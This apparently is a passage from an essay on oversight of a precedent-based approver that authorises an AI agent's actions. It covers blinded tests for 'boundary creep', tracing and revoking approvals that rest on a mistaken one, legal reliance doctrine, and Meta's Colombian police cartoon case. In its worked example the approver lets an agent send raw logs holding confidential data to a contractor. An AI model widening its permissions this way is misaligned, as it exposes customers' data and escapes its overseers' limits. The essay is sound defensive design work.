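A fair test mixes early and recent approvals, removes the dates and recorded decisions, and has people decide each case under the current written rule. These reviewers need the facts as they stood at the time, such as whether a contractor had signed a confidentiality agreement. The test should also include past denials, or reviewers will soon notice that every case was approved.

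Hiding the old decisions matters because people try to be consistent with them. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade only to match earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Neighbouring cases in a chain should also be shown far apart, since people tend to give the same verdict to two nearly identical cases when they see them side by side.

Suppose reviewers decide 100 early approvals and 100 recent ones.

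| Early approvals upheld | Recent approvals upheld | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | No movement, or a change that the reviewers accept |
| 95 | 80 | Boundary creep |
| 80 | 80 | The approver was too lenient from the start, or the rule has since tightened |
| 80 | 95 | The approver has improved, or the rule now suits recent work better |

The 15-point gap in the second row is too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 24 points). But recent requests might be harder than earlier ones, so the comparison should use the same kinds of request from both periods. When reviewers accept a change, the company should write it into the rule so that later decisions don't depend on the chain of precedents.

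Reviewers' standards can also drift during the review. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, checked for this by showing two annotators 80 items a second time without telling them. One gave the same label to 61 items and the other to 67. One annotator labelled two batches on different days. The rate of "annoying" labels was steady within each batch but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for items from 2026 papers. If a company reviewed its early approvals on Monday and its recent ones on Thursday, a jump like that could be mistaken for boundary creep. Mixing early and recent approvals in every session spreads the drift over both groups.

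Blinding cannot help if all the reviewers have grown used to the wider boundary, as NASA's engineers grew used to O-ring erosion, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the team that works with the approver.

### Revoking an approval and what rests on it

The first step after finding a bad approval is to suspend it as a precedent, before investigating further. If each approval serves as precedent for two more, five generations produce 62 descendants, and the number keeps growing during the investigation. It would stay smaller if old approvals expired.

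The next step is to trace the citations to find every approval that depends on the suspended one. In an extended version of the log example, people made two founding approvals. Approval A let the agent copy the log to an internal folder, and B let it send logs to the contractor if they contained no customer names or access tokens. The approver used A to allow C, the copy to the team's bucket, and used C to allow D, the copy of the raw log to the contractor's bucket. D is the mistake, and five later approvals cite it directly or through other approvals.

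| Approval | Rests on | Support without D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: post the raw log in the contractor's chat | D | None | Revoked |
| F: copy a cleaned log to the contractor's bucket | B and D | B covers it | Survives |
| G: copy a second cleaned log there | F | F still stands | Survives |
| H: copy the raw log to the contractor's backup server | D and E | None | Revoked |
| I: send the contractor a list of error codes | D | None | Restored by a person |

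Software can do the first part. It deletes D, starts from the founding approvals, and marks each approval that a surviving precedent covers by itself. It marks C because A covers it, F because B covers it, and then G because F covers it. Starting from the founding approvals is important because H might otherwise seem well supported by the two precedents it cites, neither of which survives the deletion of D.

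A person then reviews E, H and I under the written rule. Raw logs must stay inside the company, so the person removes E and H. The error codes contain nothing confidential, so the person approves I again, and it becomes a founding approval. C comes before D in the chain and stays, but someone should review it too, because the drift away from the original folder began with C.

F and G stay approved without review only because the reasons for allowing B apply even more strongly to them. If the approver works by similarity, nobody knows whether it would have allowed F based on B alone, so a person should decide all five again.

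The bad approval may also have added the contractor's bucket to a list of trusted destinations, supported a learned rule, or supplied a training label. Deleting the case from the case store doesn't remove any of these, so the log should record them as descendants too. An approver trained on the label may need retraining from an earlier version.

Revocation also does not affect the copy of the log that the contractor already has. The company still has to replace any access tokens in the log, ask the contractor to delete it, and find out whether customers must be notified.

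### People who relied on the old boundary

Some users will rely on permissions that the company now withdraws. For example, an engineer may have set up a nightly job that sends logs to the contractor because the approver had always allowed it. Courts face a similar problem when they overrule a precedent that people have relied on.

Under *stare decisis*, courts keep to earlier decisions unless they have a strong reason to abandon them, and a mistake alone is often not enough. The US Supreme Court also considers how poor the original reasoning was, whether judges can apply the rule in practice, and how much people have relied on it, for instance in contracts.

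Overruling a case does not automatically undo the decisions that relied on it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court left in force earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, and said that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a sufficient reason to overrule them.

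Unlike a court, an approver should suspend the approvals that relied on an overturned one until somebody has decided them again. Reopening thousands of court cases would take years and upset settled rights, while reviewing an agent's action again may take a minute. The customers whose names are in the logs also had no part in the original approval.

Courts have sometimes protected reliance by changing a rule only for the future. In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil* (1932), the Supreme Court allowed Montana's courts to reject an old precedent about railway charges while still applying it to the shipper in the case before them. The Court later turned against this practice for federal law. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), it held that once it applies a new rule to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule to every case still open. Otherwise, two people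 in the same position could get different outcomes depending on whose case came first.

A company can borrow from both. The restored boundary should apply to every action that has not yet run, including those already in the queue. For past actions, the company should not blame a user who trusted an approval in good faith. If letting something continue for a while would do little harm, the company can give notice and time to adjust. The nightly job sends confidential data, so it has to stop at once even though the engineer relies on it. A person should tell the engineer, who should also get help with a replacement, such as sending cleaned logs.

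### What late repair costs

A case at Meta, Facebook's owner, shows how one wrong decision can spread widely when software reuses it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest with officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke none of Facebook's rules.

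A human reviewer nevertheless added the image to a bank of forbidden pictures, in a section for criminal organisations. Meta's software turns each banked image into a hash and can remove matching posts automatically, including old ones. It removed the cartoon in January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters that kind of bank, so the second review evidently did not prevent the mistake.

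Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. Meta at first upheld the removal of this user's post on a different ground, incitement to violence, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta did not restore the remaining posts or cancel the penalties on users' accounts until then. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

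The bank blocked too much and matched copies of one image, so its mistakes were not boundary creep. Delay does comparable harm, however, because every use of the entry added another decision to reverse. Meta also had enough evidence to question the entry very early on. If one appeal in twenty succeeds against a correct entry, three in a row would succeed by chance only once in 8,000 times.

In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company says it expects more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, if enough of the appeals succeed, until somebody reviews it again. For some banks, Meta's teams identify heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing they would mislead without context.

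An approver of agent actions could use the same kind of breaker, but it would need a different trigger. People whose posts disappear have a reason to appeal, whereas users may never notice a mistaken approval, and the customers named in a log don't know the log was sent. The company therefore has to have people regularly re-review a sample of recent approvals, and suspend a precedent when they overturn any later approval based on it.
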